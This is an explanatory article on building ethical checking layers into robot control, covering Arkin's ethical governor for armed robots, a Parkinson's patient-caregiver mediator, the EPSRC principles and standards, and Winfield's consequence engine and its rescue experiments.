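# Building ethical rules into robot control: ethical governors, checking layers and standards

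## Robot control and the idea of a checking layer

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and moves something in response. Robots that work near people can injure them, or harm them in less physical ways, such as by recording private moments or deceiving a confused patient. Engineers have tried two ways of putting ethical limits on robots. One is to add a checking layer to the control software, which examines an action the robot is about to take and can block, change or replace it before the motors move. The other is to write standards that set out for designers which harms to look for, what the robot should record and who is responsible for the result.

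The research community behind the first approach is small. Scallan (2026), in *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*, reports from a tutorial at the third workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots, held in Manchester in November 2026. The workshop's programme chair, Louise Dennis, recalled that perhaps five people came to the first one. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2025), who built some of the best-known laboratory ethical robots, wrote in mid-2025 that none existed outside research. He meant robots that reason about ethical rules, not the common kind that simply stop when someone steps in front of them.

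### From goal to movement

Software connects a robot's sensors (cameras, range-finders, touch switches) to its actuators (the motors that turn wheels and joints). The main controller is the part of this software that pursues the robot's task. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, describe its work at three levels. At the top level, it sets a long-term goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. At the middle level, it breaks the goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. At the bottom level, it turns each task into motor actions, such as raising the arm to the doorknob and turning the wrist. They admit that this is a simplification, and some robots have only the bottom level.

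Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recounts an old dispute in robotics over how much a robot should plan before it moves. Until the mid-1980s most researchers favoured deliberative control, also known as sense-plan-act, in which the robot builds a model of the world from its sensor data, computes a plan, then carries it out. Planning is slow, so the world can change before the plan is ready. A step can also have an unexpected result, and the robot then carries out the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to press its stop button.

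Reactive control ties sensors closely to motors and keeps as little memory as possible. Rodney Brooks's 1986 subsumption architecture used this approach to make robots much faster. But a robot with no memory can drive into a wall it detected a second earlier if its ultrasonic sensor momentarily loses the wall. Herbert, the most ambitious subsumption robot, was built to fetch soda cans around an office, but Gat found no record of it ever completing the job without a fault.

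Around 1991, at least three groups more or less independently developed a design with fast feedback loops at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a sequencer between them that selects which loop to run. The loops store almost no information, the sequencer stores a record of what has happened, and the planner stores predictions. This division limits what an ethical check can do, depending on where it is placed. A check among the feedback loops has to finish within a small, fixed time, so it can compare a speed or a distance with a threshold but can't work out where a child will be in five seconds. A check beside the planner can look ahead, but the robot may have switched behaviour several times before the answer arrives.

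### A hot drink and a child

Suppose a care robot works in a family house. A grandfather asks for tea, and a small child is playing on the rug between him and the kitchen. The robot's goal is to bring the tea. Its tasks are to pick up the cup, cross the room and hand him the cup, and its actions are wheel speeds and joint angles.

A check could be made at any of these levels. Checking the goal would mean deciding whether the robot should bring near-boiling tea into this room at all. Checking the tasks would mean testing the route, which passes within the child's reach. Checking the actions might reveal that the arm swings the cup outwards at the height of the child's head. Goals are the hardest of the three to judge directly, because "bring tea" looks harmless until someone works out the movements it leads to. Vanderelst and Winfield therefore propose translating goals and tasks into actions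 and judging the outcome of those actions.

The simplest thing a checking layer can do is veto a plan. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a rule-based governor that works this way. The main controller submits its plan and carries it out only if the governor finds that it breaks no rules. Ronald Arkin's governor for autonomous weapons is the best-known example. A veto isn't automatically safe, however, because it can stop a robot while it is holding a hot cup next to a child.

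A layer with more power could modify the action, keeping the route but slowing the wheels and drawing the cup in against the robot's body. It could also replace the action, sending the robot behind the sofa or having it put the cup on the kitchen counter and wait. Finally, the layer could start an action of its own. Suppose the robot has delivered the tea and the child now reaches for the cup on the side table. The main controller has finished its task and proposes nothing, so there is nothing to veto, and the layer can help only if it can start something itself, such as a spoken warning. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, call this ability proactivity. They found that most of the systems researchers had built could only veto or rank what the underlying software suggested.

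A layer with more power over the robot can do harm in more ways, for example by sending the robot towards a child it was supposed to protect. It also depends more on the information it receives. Before any rule about children can apply, some part of the system has to turn camera data into a statement like "a child is within reach of the cup". Dennis and Fisher observe that the published demonstrations either used very simple methods for this step or supplied the facts ready-made. A good result in such a demonstration is therefore much stronger evidence that the rules work than that a robot would behave well in a real living room.

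### Explicit rules without a moral agent

Does a robot that applies a rule about hot drinks thereby count as a moral being? The philosopher James Moor gave the field its usual vocabulary for the question. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes the following classes of machine:

- An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduces the exploitation of children as riders.
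- An *implicit ethical agent* has an ethical consideration fixed in its design, like the cockpit alarm that warns a pilot of the ground.
- An *explicit ethical agent* picks out the ethically relevant facts in a variety of situations and works out what to do from general principles, including when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* makes such judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the prime example.

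The care robot is an ethical-impact agent if it carries anything hot. It becomes an implicit agent if it has a sensor that cuts the motors whenever a person comes too close. If it weighs the grandfather's request against the risk to the child, it is at least a simple explicit agent. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) says that the difference between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes only one of degree, and that an explicit agent need only "act as if it had" general principles.

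Moor argues that explicit agents can do without consciousness. A chess program plays well without awareness because it receives the right information about the position and processes it well, and Moor sees no reason why a machine couldn't handle a limited range of ethical decisions in the same way. He also argues that these agents don't need free will. On one common view, people need it to resist temptation, but engineers can build a robot without the temptation. If a robot behaves badly, Moor thinks it should be repaired rather than blamed.

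Winfield applied Moor's scheme to his own laboratory robot in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015). The robot simulated the consequences of its possible actions and chose among them by a harm-minimising rule, so he classed it as an explicit agent. He also called it an "ethical zombie", because the hard-coded rule compelled its choices and it could not justify them afterwards. Dennis and Fisher read Moor more strictly and expect an explicit agent to be able to justify what it chose. Their requirement is more useful to engineers, because a program can report which rule it applied, and to what facts, without any inner life.

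*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) casts doubt on whether "machine ethics" is a consistent notion. Weak versions describe something as "having an ethics" that nobody would normally accept as such, while strong versions may describe machines that don't exist. This is a fair objection to the term, but a rule that keeps hot tea away from children can work or fail regardless of what we call the machine that applies it.

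### Rules for robots and rules for people

The most famous rules for robots are the three laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction. A robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people, unless that would break the first law. And it must protect itself, unless that would break either of the others. Moor points out that a robot that took the first law literally might have to roam the world preventing harm to strangers, or obstruct its owner's plans because nearly every plan involves some risk.

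In September 2010 two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to think about real robots. The result, known as the EPSRC Principles of Robotics after the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, went online in 2011. It appeared in a journal only later, as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, explain. They reject Asimov's laws partly on practical grounds: a robot can't know every way in which a person might come to harm, and even people misunderstand orders. Their main objection is that the laws address the wrong party. Robots are tools, and the people who design, sell and use them must be the subjects of any law. In paraphrase, the five principles are these:

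1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are artefacts, and designers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
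5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The commentary gives the example of a care robot that watches a frail person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. This might be useful, but the robot's designers have to weigh that benefit against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment. The group deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into a robot. For the fifth principle, the group suggested a public register like the one for cars.

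Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics worried most about the charisma of robots and people's eagerness to invest their own identity in them. A company or government could exploit this by presenting the robot as the responsible party. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, objects that the principles too easily assume we know the limits of future robots, some of which may combine the properties of tools with psychological capacities. Prescott accepts that most present robots are little more than tools, so the objection concerns how long the principles will last much more than who should be responsible for a care robot today.

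Robin Murphy and David Woods's 2009 laws, reprinted in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics*, address both people and robots. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the combined human-robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards. The second requires the robot to respond to people as their roles demand. The EPSRC principles don't rule out a checking layer. Under the second principle, designers should make robots act lawfully, and a checking layer is one way to do that. Winfield helped draft the principles and later, with Vanderelst, programmed a robot with Asimov's laws. They used the laws as a convenient test case and did not recommend them for practical use.

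Principles like these are too general to build to, but technical standards can be more specific. A technical standard is a written description of an agreed way of doing something. According to Bryson and Winfield (2017), in *Standardizing Ethical Design for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a system complies if someone can show that it does things as the standard prescribes, and compliance gives users confidence in its safety or reliability. Working groups of experts draft standards for bodies such as the British Standards Institution, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE. Most standards are voluntary unless a regulation makes them compulsory. Some set requirements for the finished robot, such as the safety requirements for personal care robots in ISO 13482. Others cover how the maker works, such as IEEE 7000, from 2021,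 which sets out steps for addressing ethical concerns during design. A company could follow all of those steps and still sell a robot that spills tea. Its compliance would show that it had looked for the hazard in an orderly way, but not that it had removed it.

### A separate layer or a better controller

Vanderelst and Winfield concede that the functions of an ethical layer could be spread through the main controller, and that animals probably make moral decisions with the same machinery they use for other decisions. They give practical reasons for keeping the layer separate. One standard design could serve many kinds of robot. Because the layer is the last stage before execution, it can also act as a fail-safe. Engineers can verify it without examining the rest of the software, and can adapt it to a setting, such as a factory or a nursery, or to a user's preferences. The layer also helps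 with accountability, because it holds all the data behind each intervention and can produce a report when something goes wrong.

Verifiability looks like the strongest of these. A main controller may use planning or learning methods that are hard to prove correct, but a small set of rules above it is easier to verify. Dennis and Fisher add that engineers can then verify the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence it receives. Engineers still have to check that accuracy, because a proof that the robot never carries hot tea past a detected child does not cover a child the robot fails to detect.

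If an owner can change a robot's settings, so can someone malicious. By 2018 Winfield thought this risk serious enough to doubt that it was wise to put ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots, according to Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*. The damage could also be accidental. Nallur notes that a small mistake in the code of Vanderelst and Winfield's own robot could completely reverse its priorities.

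The alternative is to build the constraints into the main controller, so that it doesn't propose the dangerous route. Arkin's architecture also included an option to constrain the robot's behaviours directly, alongside the governor. The choice between a separate check and built-in constraints has become more pressing with vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements. One of these, SafeVLA, learns its safety constraints during training. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training typically treats safety violations as a penalty to be weighed against reward. The robot's conduct then depends on probabilities, with no firm limit when it acts.

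Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, instead put a separate layer around a general-purpose controller. In an air hockey test, the layer kept the robot from colliding with its surroundings without any extra safety training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a separate filter can also enforce limits specific to the place where the robot is used. A household's rule about hot drinks would be such a limit.

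*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues, by contrast, that designers must build safety in from the beginning because they cannot add it once the robot is finished. But it also grants that no training will cover every situation a robot may meet, which is a good reason to keep a separate check even on a carefully trained controller. A layer that can only veto also needs a good controller. If every route the controller proposes runs past the child, the layer can stop the robot, but it can't get the tea to the armchair.

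## Governors that test actions against rules

An ethical governor is a checking layer that tests a robot's proposed actions against explicit prohibitions and obligations. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, published the first practical design in 2009. It was designed to decide whether an armed robot may fire. They named it after James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. Like Watt's governor, it is an addition to an existing machine. Engineers can install it between the main controller and the actuators, even on a robot that does no planning.

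The US Army Research Office paid for the project with a three-year, $300,000 grant. In Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, Arkin calls it "a hard sell". He hypothesized that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers. The governor was meant only to show that software given the right facts could hold a robot to the laws of war.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, define that job formally. Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make, and let ρ be the response that the main controller proposes. Some members of P are lethal responses that break the rules, and these form the subset P_unethical. Every response that the governor lets through must satisfy

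ρ ∉ P_unethical

If the proposed response belongs to the subset, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response ∅, meaning that the robot doesn't fire. Deciding which responses belong to the subset is the hard part, and most of the design is a procedure for doing that.

### How the rules are written and stored

The designers call each rule a constraint and store it as a record with fixed fields. This is the record, in paraphrase, for a rule that protects cultural sites:

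| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Ban on attacks near cultural sites |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Logical form | The robot has identified the target AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

The classification field assigns each rule to a group, such as proportionality or discrimination (telling fighters from civilians), so that the governor can go through the rules in order. The origin and descriptions are included so that a human operator can read why the governor allowed or blocked a strike, and they do not affect the decision.

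The logical form is an ordinary statement that is either true or false of the situation. Deontic logic, the logic of duties, has its own symbols for what is forbidden, obligatory and permitted. Arkin and colleagues did without it because the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they forbid and require. They used the "type" field instead, so if the statement is true and the type is "prohibition", the robot must not fire. They thought deontic logic would suit healthcare better, where a robot would have to reason more deeply about its duties.

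The governor keeps its rules in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply to every mission and seldom change. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, the orders that govern the use of force in one operation. The design requires "two-key" permission for any change to long-term memory, presumably so that no single person can rewrite the laws of war before a mission. The laws of war supply prohibitions, and only the rules of engagement can oblige the robot to fire.

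### From a proposed strike to a decision

Before the cycle can start, someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. The governor then works through these steps:

1. The main controller proposes to engage a target.
2. An evidence generator turns sensor data, mission information and outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". It posts them on a shared memory called the evidence blackboard. Every new proposal makes it compute them afresh.
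3. The governor retrieves all the active constraints from both databases.
4. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot can't engage, though it can manoeuvre to get a better look.
5. It tests the prohibitions. All of them must come out false, so a single true one blocks the strike.
6. It tests the obligations. At least one must come out true.
7. It looks for a proportionate way of carrying out the strike.
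8. It releases the action or suppresses it. After a suppression, the planning software and the operator receive the constraint that caused it, so that they can plan again.

If a target has surrendered or is wounded, a separate branch makes the robot reclassify the person as a noncombatant and tell friendly forces to take them prisoner.

Arkin's governor checks the prohibitions first, so an order to attack can never outweigh a law of war inside the algorithm. It also requires a true obligation before the robot can fire, so the robot holds its fire when no rule covers the target. The simple rule-based governor that Nallur describes instead allows any plan that breaks no rule. Arkin's arrangement is more cautious for a weapon, but it would suit the tea-carrying robot poorly, because that robot would need a positive duty to deliver each cup.

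Proportionality is the requirement that the harm done by an attack should not be out of proportion to its military purpose. The governor compares the available ways of making the strike and discards any that would break a prohibition. It estimates the harm from each of the others and keeps the least harmful. If that is still too much for the target in question, it tries less destructive means, and if none is acceptable it blocks the strike. The limit comes from a table in which 1 is the lowest military necessity and 5 the highest:

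| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The designers presented these values as hypothetical. In the prototype, levels 3 and 4 are identical and level 5 has no ceiling, so the prohibitions are the only firm limits for the most important targets.

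The search for the least harmful option draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The traditional doctrine of double effect excuses foreseen civilian deaths if nobody intended them and they are not disproportionate. Walzer's principle also requires the attacker to actively try to reduce those deaths. In the 2009 version, the main algorithm went straight from this search to engaging the target, and the component that estimates the damage handled any refusal. Arkin and colleagues later added refusal to the main algorithm as a separate branch.

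### A cemetery, a hospital and a taxi

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for autonomous robots. A simulated unmanned aircraft flew a fixed route over two zones where its orders allowed attacks. The first contained a cemetery, and the second contained a hospital and an apartment building. The targets were small groups of enemy troops and vehicles, with a military necessity of 2. The team set the main controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that any restraint had to come from the governor. They expected a real system to constrain the main controller as well.

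In the first scenario, loosely based on a real event, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The main controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator records that the target is a gathering of troops, that the aircraft has identified it, and that it is inside the permitted zone and close to a cultural landmark. These facts trigger the prohibition on attacks near cultural sites, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason. The aircraft then continues its mission.

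Most people would want this result, but the governor stopped the attack under a rule that protects the cemetery, not funerals. The rule would not have applied to the same mourners in an open field.

In the second, harder scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped with the hospital to its west, the apartment building to its north and a taxi to its south. The initial check finds no violated prohibition, and the rules of engagement require the robot to attack convoys at this level of necessity, so the governor searches for a position to strike from. It rejects positions where the strike would damage the hospital, because the laws of war forbid that outright. It also rejects those where the strike would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. It finds one position that spares both buildings and permits the attack from there, although the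 strike may still kill the people in the taxi.

The three groups of civilians had different levels of protection. The hospital's protection was absolute. The apartment building's depended on the table, and a higher necessity score might have removed it. The people in the taxi had no protection beyond the governor's search for the least harmful option, because the prototype counted their possible deaths as low collateral damage. A human commander might lawfully reach the same decision, but this one depended on a score that a person had assigned and on someone's view of how many deaths are "low", and the governor could not check either.

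An estimate of harm can also be wrong. To handle this, the team designed a companion component, the ethical adaptor, which keeps a running total that they call guilt. The total rises when a strike does more damage than predicted or when people criticise the robot. As the total rises, the robot loses access to its weapons step by step, and above a set limit it may not fire again until people have reviewed the mission.

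### Knowing who the target is

All of this depends on step 4. The design assumes that the robot can identify its targets accurately in the confusion of battle and correctly estimate how certain each identification is. For each person or object, the perception software has to supply a class p, such as "combatant", and a certainty λ. The target counts as identified if λ reaches a threshold τ that people set before the mission. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that accurate identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations at the time. In the simulations, the team supplied the correct information as part of each scenario.

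A certainty figure can mislead even when the sensor is good. In an invented example, a camera system correctly labels 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians in a town of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are fighters. It correctly marks 19 people as fighters, but also marks 49 of the 980 civilians as fighters, so nearly three-quarters of the people it marks as fighters are civilians. If the system attaches a certainty of 95 per cent to each label, a governor with a threshold of 90 per cent will accept all 68 fighter labels. To be safe, λ would have to take account of how rare fighters are in that place on that day, which is much harder to know than how often the camera is right.

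Once λ passes the threshold, the blackboard holds the assertion that the robot has identified the target. The governor then applies its rules as if this were true, without accounting for any remaining doubt.

Missing information also has opposite effects at different steps. If the robot fails to identify a target, it can't fire. But if it fails to notice a hospital, the prohibition on damaging hospitals evaluates to false, which the algorithm as written counts in favour of firing. Mission maps would help with a long-established hospital, but not with a clinic that opened in a school yesterday.

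Arkin and colleagues expected robots to overcome this because they would have faster processing, a wider range of sensors than people have, and networks that combine data from many viewpoints at once. These are good reasons to think a machine could find a rifle or a vehicle better than a soldier can, but weaker reasons to think it could tell whether the man with the rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals, because that depends on what he is doing there and why.

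### The argument over military use

Arkin's main reply to the problem of telling fighters from civilians is to limit where armed forces use such robots. In Robohub's *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), he recommends them only for very narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, and only in high-intensity war between states, not in modern counter-insurgency. Narrow tasks also make the rules easier to write, since he considers it impossible to encode all the laws of war and asks only for those that bear on the task. He rules out learning in the field because he fears the robot would start to generalise about whom it may attack.

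This limit is a large concession. Arkin and colleagues pointed to armed drones in Iraq and Afghanistan as a sign of where warfare was heading, and those wars were largely the kind he excludes. The governor also can't enforce the limit, because it can check whether a target is inside a zone, but commanders decide what kind of war to use it in.

Another objection is that a table can't capture proportionality. The law requires a judgement about a particular attack, and the prototype replaces it with a score from 1 to 5 and four grades of damage. Arkin answers that people still make the judgement, because a human assigns the military necessity of each target. That is true, but the software still estimates the harm, and it combines damage to buildings and casualties on all sides into a single figure to compare options. A designer therefore has to decide in advance how to weigh damage to buildings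 against lives, without knowing the particular case.

The robot cannot override the governor's prohibitions, but its operators can. If they insist on a strike that the governor has blocked, a separate component called the responsibility advisor explains the refusal and requires two people to approve the attack. The system then notifies military lawyers, which Arkin hoped would deter illegal attacks.

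Arkin told Robohub that the project ended around 2010 and that the team built the prototype as a proof of concept, never intending it for the field. He described it as one way to do the job and didn't claim it was the best. The simulations meet that limited goal by showing that the algorithm runs and gives the intended answers in scenarios its own designers wrote. They can't show how often it would be wrong with real sensors, and Arkin's hypothesis about humane robots depends on that error rate. According to Communications of the ACM, the Defense Department gave him little or no feedback on the finished system.

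Amanda Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, questions the whole approach. She sees value in further work on robots that behave ethically, but given the technology at the time, she considered it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence and an understanding of the social setting. Arkin partly agrees, in that he lists only narrow uses for his robots. They differ over whether any use of lethal force is narrow enough to avoid such situations. For example, a house that soldiers are clearing may well have a family in it.

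Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The 128 states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding text, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open, so a later meeting could still make it a binding protocol. For now, anyone filling a governor's long-term memory would have to work from the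 general laws of war.

### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin's laboratory later adapted the governor for use with Parkinson's patients and their caregivers. Parkinson's disease can weaken control of the facial muscles until the face looks blank. Pettinati and Arkin (2018), in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, note that even experienced caregivers tend to see patients with this symptom as more depressed and less mentally able than patients without it. This harms the relationship, and the patient may lose dignity. The laboratory proposed that a robot could sit with the patient and caregiver and step in when their interaction went wrong.

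Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, kept much of the military design. Sensors feed an evidence generator, which posts assertions on a blackboard, and the governor compares them with stored rules. But this governor checks the behaviour of the people in the room, while the military version checks the robot's own proposed actions. The robot does nothing unless somebody breaks a rule. It must then start an action of its own, which Dennis and Fisher would call proactivity, so each rule's record has an extra field that links the rule to a response.

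The governor has six rules, four prohibitions and two obligations:

| Rule | What triggers it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual level for a set time | Tries to calm the patient |
| No foul language | The patient's foul words pass a set number | Tries to calm the patient |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from sounds like "uh-huh" | Tries to calm the patient |
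| No withdrawal | The patient stays quiet for too long | Asks if the patient feels bad, invites an answer or tells a joke |
| Stay to the end | The seat sensor does not detect the patient for a set time | Asks the patient to come back |
| Safety | Either person is in a situation on a list of known risks | Says that it isn't safe and asks them to stop |

The yelling rule turns a social norm into something a robot can measure. During the first few minutes of a session, the robot records the average loudness α of the patient's voice. The patient counts as yelling if their voice stays above α + τ for longer than a set time, where τ is a margin that the researchers planned to find by experiment. Using the patient's own average is sensible because some people normally speak loudly. But if a patient arrives angry, early shouting would raise the baseline, and the robot could miss later yelling.

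Several rules can apply at once. Suppose a patient swears while doing something on the list of risks. Safety has the highest priority, so the robot turns its head to the patient and says, "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." It speaks only one line at a time, but it may add a gesture from the set of calming actions if the movements don't conflict. If rules have equal priority, it picks one at random. It also records what it has tried and drops an intervention if the same violation keeps happening afterwards.

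The rules are oddly one-sided for a system whose purpose is to protect patients' dignity. Only the safety rule takes the caregiver into account. A caregiver could shout at the patient throughout the session without breaking any of the other five rules. This may be partly because the main source for the three rules about anger is a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse, which tells staff how to handle angry patients.

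The rule against withdrawal treats silence as a sign that the patient doesn't want to take part, and Shim and Arkin suggest using posture and gaze to confirm this. But the condition that prompted the project limits all nonverbal expression, not just facial expression. The robot might therefore repeat the caregivers' mistake and interpret a symptom as unwillingness to take part.

Shim and Arkin first asked an expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's disease to review the rules. The expert wanted safety to come before everything else and each patient's medical history to count for more. The expert also warned that some of the robot's lines blamed patients, and the researchers reworded those lines.

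They then put the governor on a humanoid robot and filmed it intervening in staged situations. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about what the robot did (Shim, *Intervening Ethical Governor*). The nine participants had mixed views (Torres, 2017, *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*). They liked the focus on safety but disliked the robot's commanding and critical tone, worried about privacy, and asked whether both people would have consented to having it there. By this time the robot's line for an upset patient was "I understand. Let's calm down a little bit!", which is gentler than the 2015 wording, but one participant still said they would "smack" a robot that told them to calm down.

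Nine people watching a video can tell designers that one of the robot's lines is irritating, but not whether the robot detects real quarrels reliably or whether patients and caregivers get on better with it in the room. Arkin said in 2017 that the team had not yet tested the robot with Parkinson's patients and hoped to do so in the last year of the grant.

The laboratory's next model, Pettinati and Arkin's 2018 design, dealt with the one-sidedness. It treats the caregiver as the more powerful of the two. The robot looks for signs of inattention or aggression, such as an averted gaze or a raised voice, and then tries to encourage empathy. It also checks whether each person responds to what the other is feeling, which none of the six rules covered.

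In a later experiment, Pettinati and Arkin had 31 students argue about a law that allowed concealed guns on their campus. Each student's opponent was secretly working for the researchers, and a small robot beside them made slow movements unrelated to the conversation. After excluding three sessions, they found that the robot had little influence on the argument, which gives them a baseline for testing a robot that does intervene. They also warn that loudness alone can't identify a damaging conflict. Most of the 2015 rules make the robot tell people how to behave, but Pettinati and Arkin would rather it helped them understand each other.

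## Engines that predict consequences before acting

Arkin's governor mostly checks a proposed action against rules that depend on the present scene, such as whether a cemetery is nearby. A consequence engine is a checking layer that simulates what would happen to the robot and to people nearby under each action the robot could take. It then uses an ethical rule to choose among those actions.

Until 2014 Winfield thought that nobody could build an ethical robot, but a simple case helped to change his mind. Someone who isn't looking is about to walk into a hole in the pavement, and a passer-by intervenes. The passer-by does this partly out of good character, but also has to foresee the fall. Roboticists already had software for that kind of foresight in the simulators they used to test a robot's program before running it on the real machine. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and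 Liu (2014) connected a simulator to a working robot.

Their design repeats a short cycle:

1. A tracking system supplies the current positions and headings of the robot and the human.
2. The engine takes one of the robot's possible next actions and simulates the robot carrying it out while the human continues as before.
3. An evaluator gives the outcome one danger score for the robot and another for the human.
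4. The engine repeats this for every other possible action.
5. A final component, the safety/ethical logic, compares the scores and passes the result to the main controller.

The engine runs in parallel with the main controller, which can work normally without it. An article on Robohub stresses that the engine only inhibits bad actions and never commands good ones. In practice there may be little difference between inhibiting and commanding, because ruling out every action but one determines what the robot does.

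### A hole in the ground

Suppose a robot and a person are both moving towards a hole, and the person hasn't noticed it. The robot has four possible actions. Winfield and colleagues score each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
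| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The two bump into each other |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human.

Here the human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. The scores differ, so the second branch applies, and "ahead and right" has the lowest. The robot deliberately drives into the human because a bump would do less harm than a fall. A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still.

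Standing still scores 10 in this table. Arkin's governor defaults to inaction whenever it blocks a strike, which makes sense for a weapon. The consequence engine evaluates inaction like any other option, so it can rate doing nothing among the worst. Winfield and colleagues note that this resembles the part of Asimov's first law about harm through inaction.

Any difference in the human's scores, however small, triggers the rule's second branch, where the robot's own score no longer counts. Read literally, the rule would have the robot drive into the hole to spare someone a trivial injury.

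The robot that the team tested gave each action a single score and chose the action with the highest score, rather than using the if-then rule (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*). The score was a weighted sum of how close the action would bring the robot to its goal, whether it would endanger the robot, whether it would endanger a human, and how close it would bring the robot to the humans.

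If the robot chooses the action with the lowest sum of the danger scores in the table, the weights decide whether it rescues the person. If both scores count equally, the collision totals 8 and standing still totals 10, so the robot rescues the person. If the robot's own danger counts double, the collision totals 12 and standing still still totals 10, so the robot lets the person fall. The result changes once the robot's danger counts one and a half times as much as the human's. Dennis and colleagues note that suitable weights can make a sum reproduce the rule's strict priority, and that the team chose its weights to do so.

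Whenever the simulation predicted danger for someone else, one term in the sum also favoured actions that moved the robot towards them. Winfield and colleagues say this term wasn't strictly necessary but made the robot react much faster. The designers therefore wrote part of the rescuing behaviour in by hand instead of having the robot derive all of it from predicted outcomes.

### One rescue and two

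The team tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine, and robot H stood in for the human. H drove straight ahead and steered away from obstacles, but it could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A tracking system gave A the position of everything in it, and a laptop ran the simulator because A's own computer was too weak.

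The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. The engine began a new cycle every half second, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement per cycle. Each option took 10 seconds of simulated time, so the engine could test about 30 options. The team laid a grid of 30 possible next positions for A over the area around the hole and the goal.

In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole in every run. In the second, H headed for the hole. A left its course and drove in front of H, and H's obstacle avoidance then turned H away from the hole. A went on to its goal, and this too worked in every run.

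Winfield says that the collision in the scoring table, which scored 4, really stood for simple obstacle avoidance, so no collision had to happen. The rescue depended on H swerving when something got in its way, as it was programmed to do. A person might trip over the robot, or step around it and carry on into the hole.

For the third trial the team added another proxy human, H2. Both started at the same distance from the hole and pointed towards it. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of the 33 runs:

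| Robots saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

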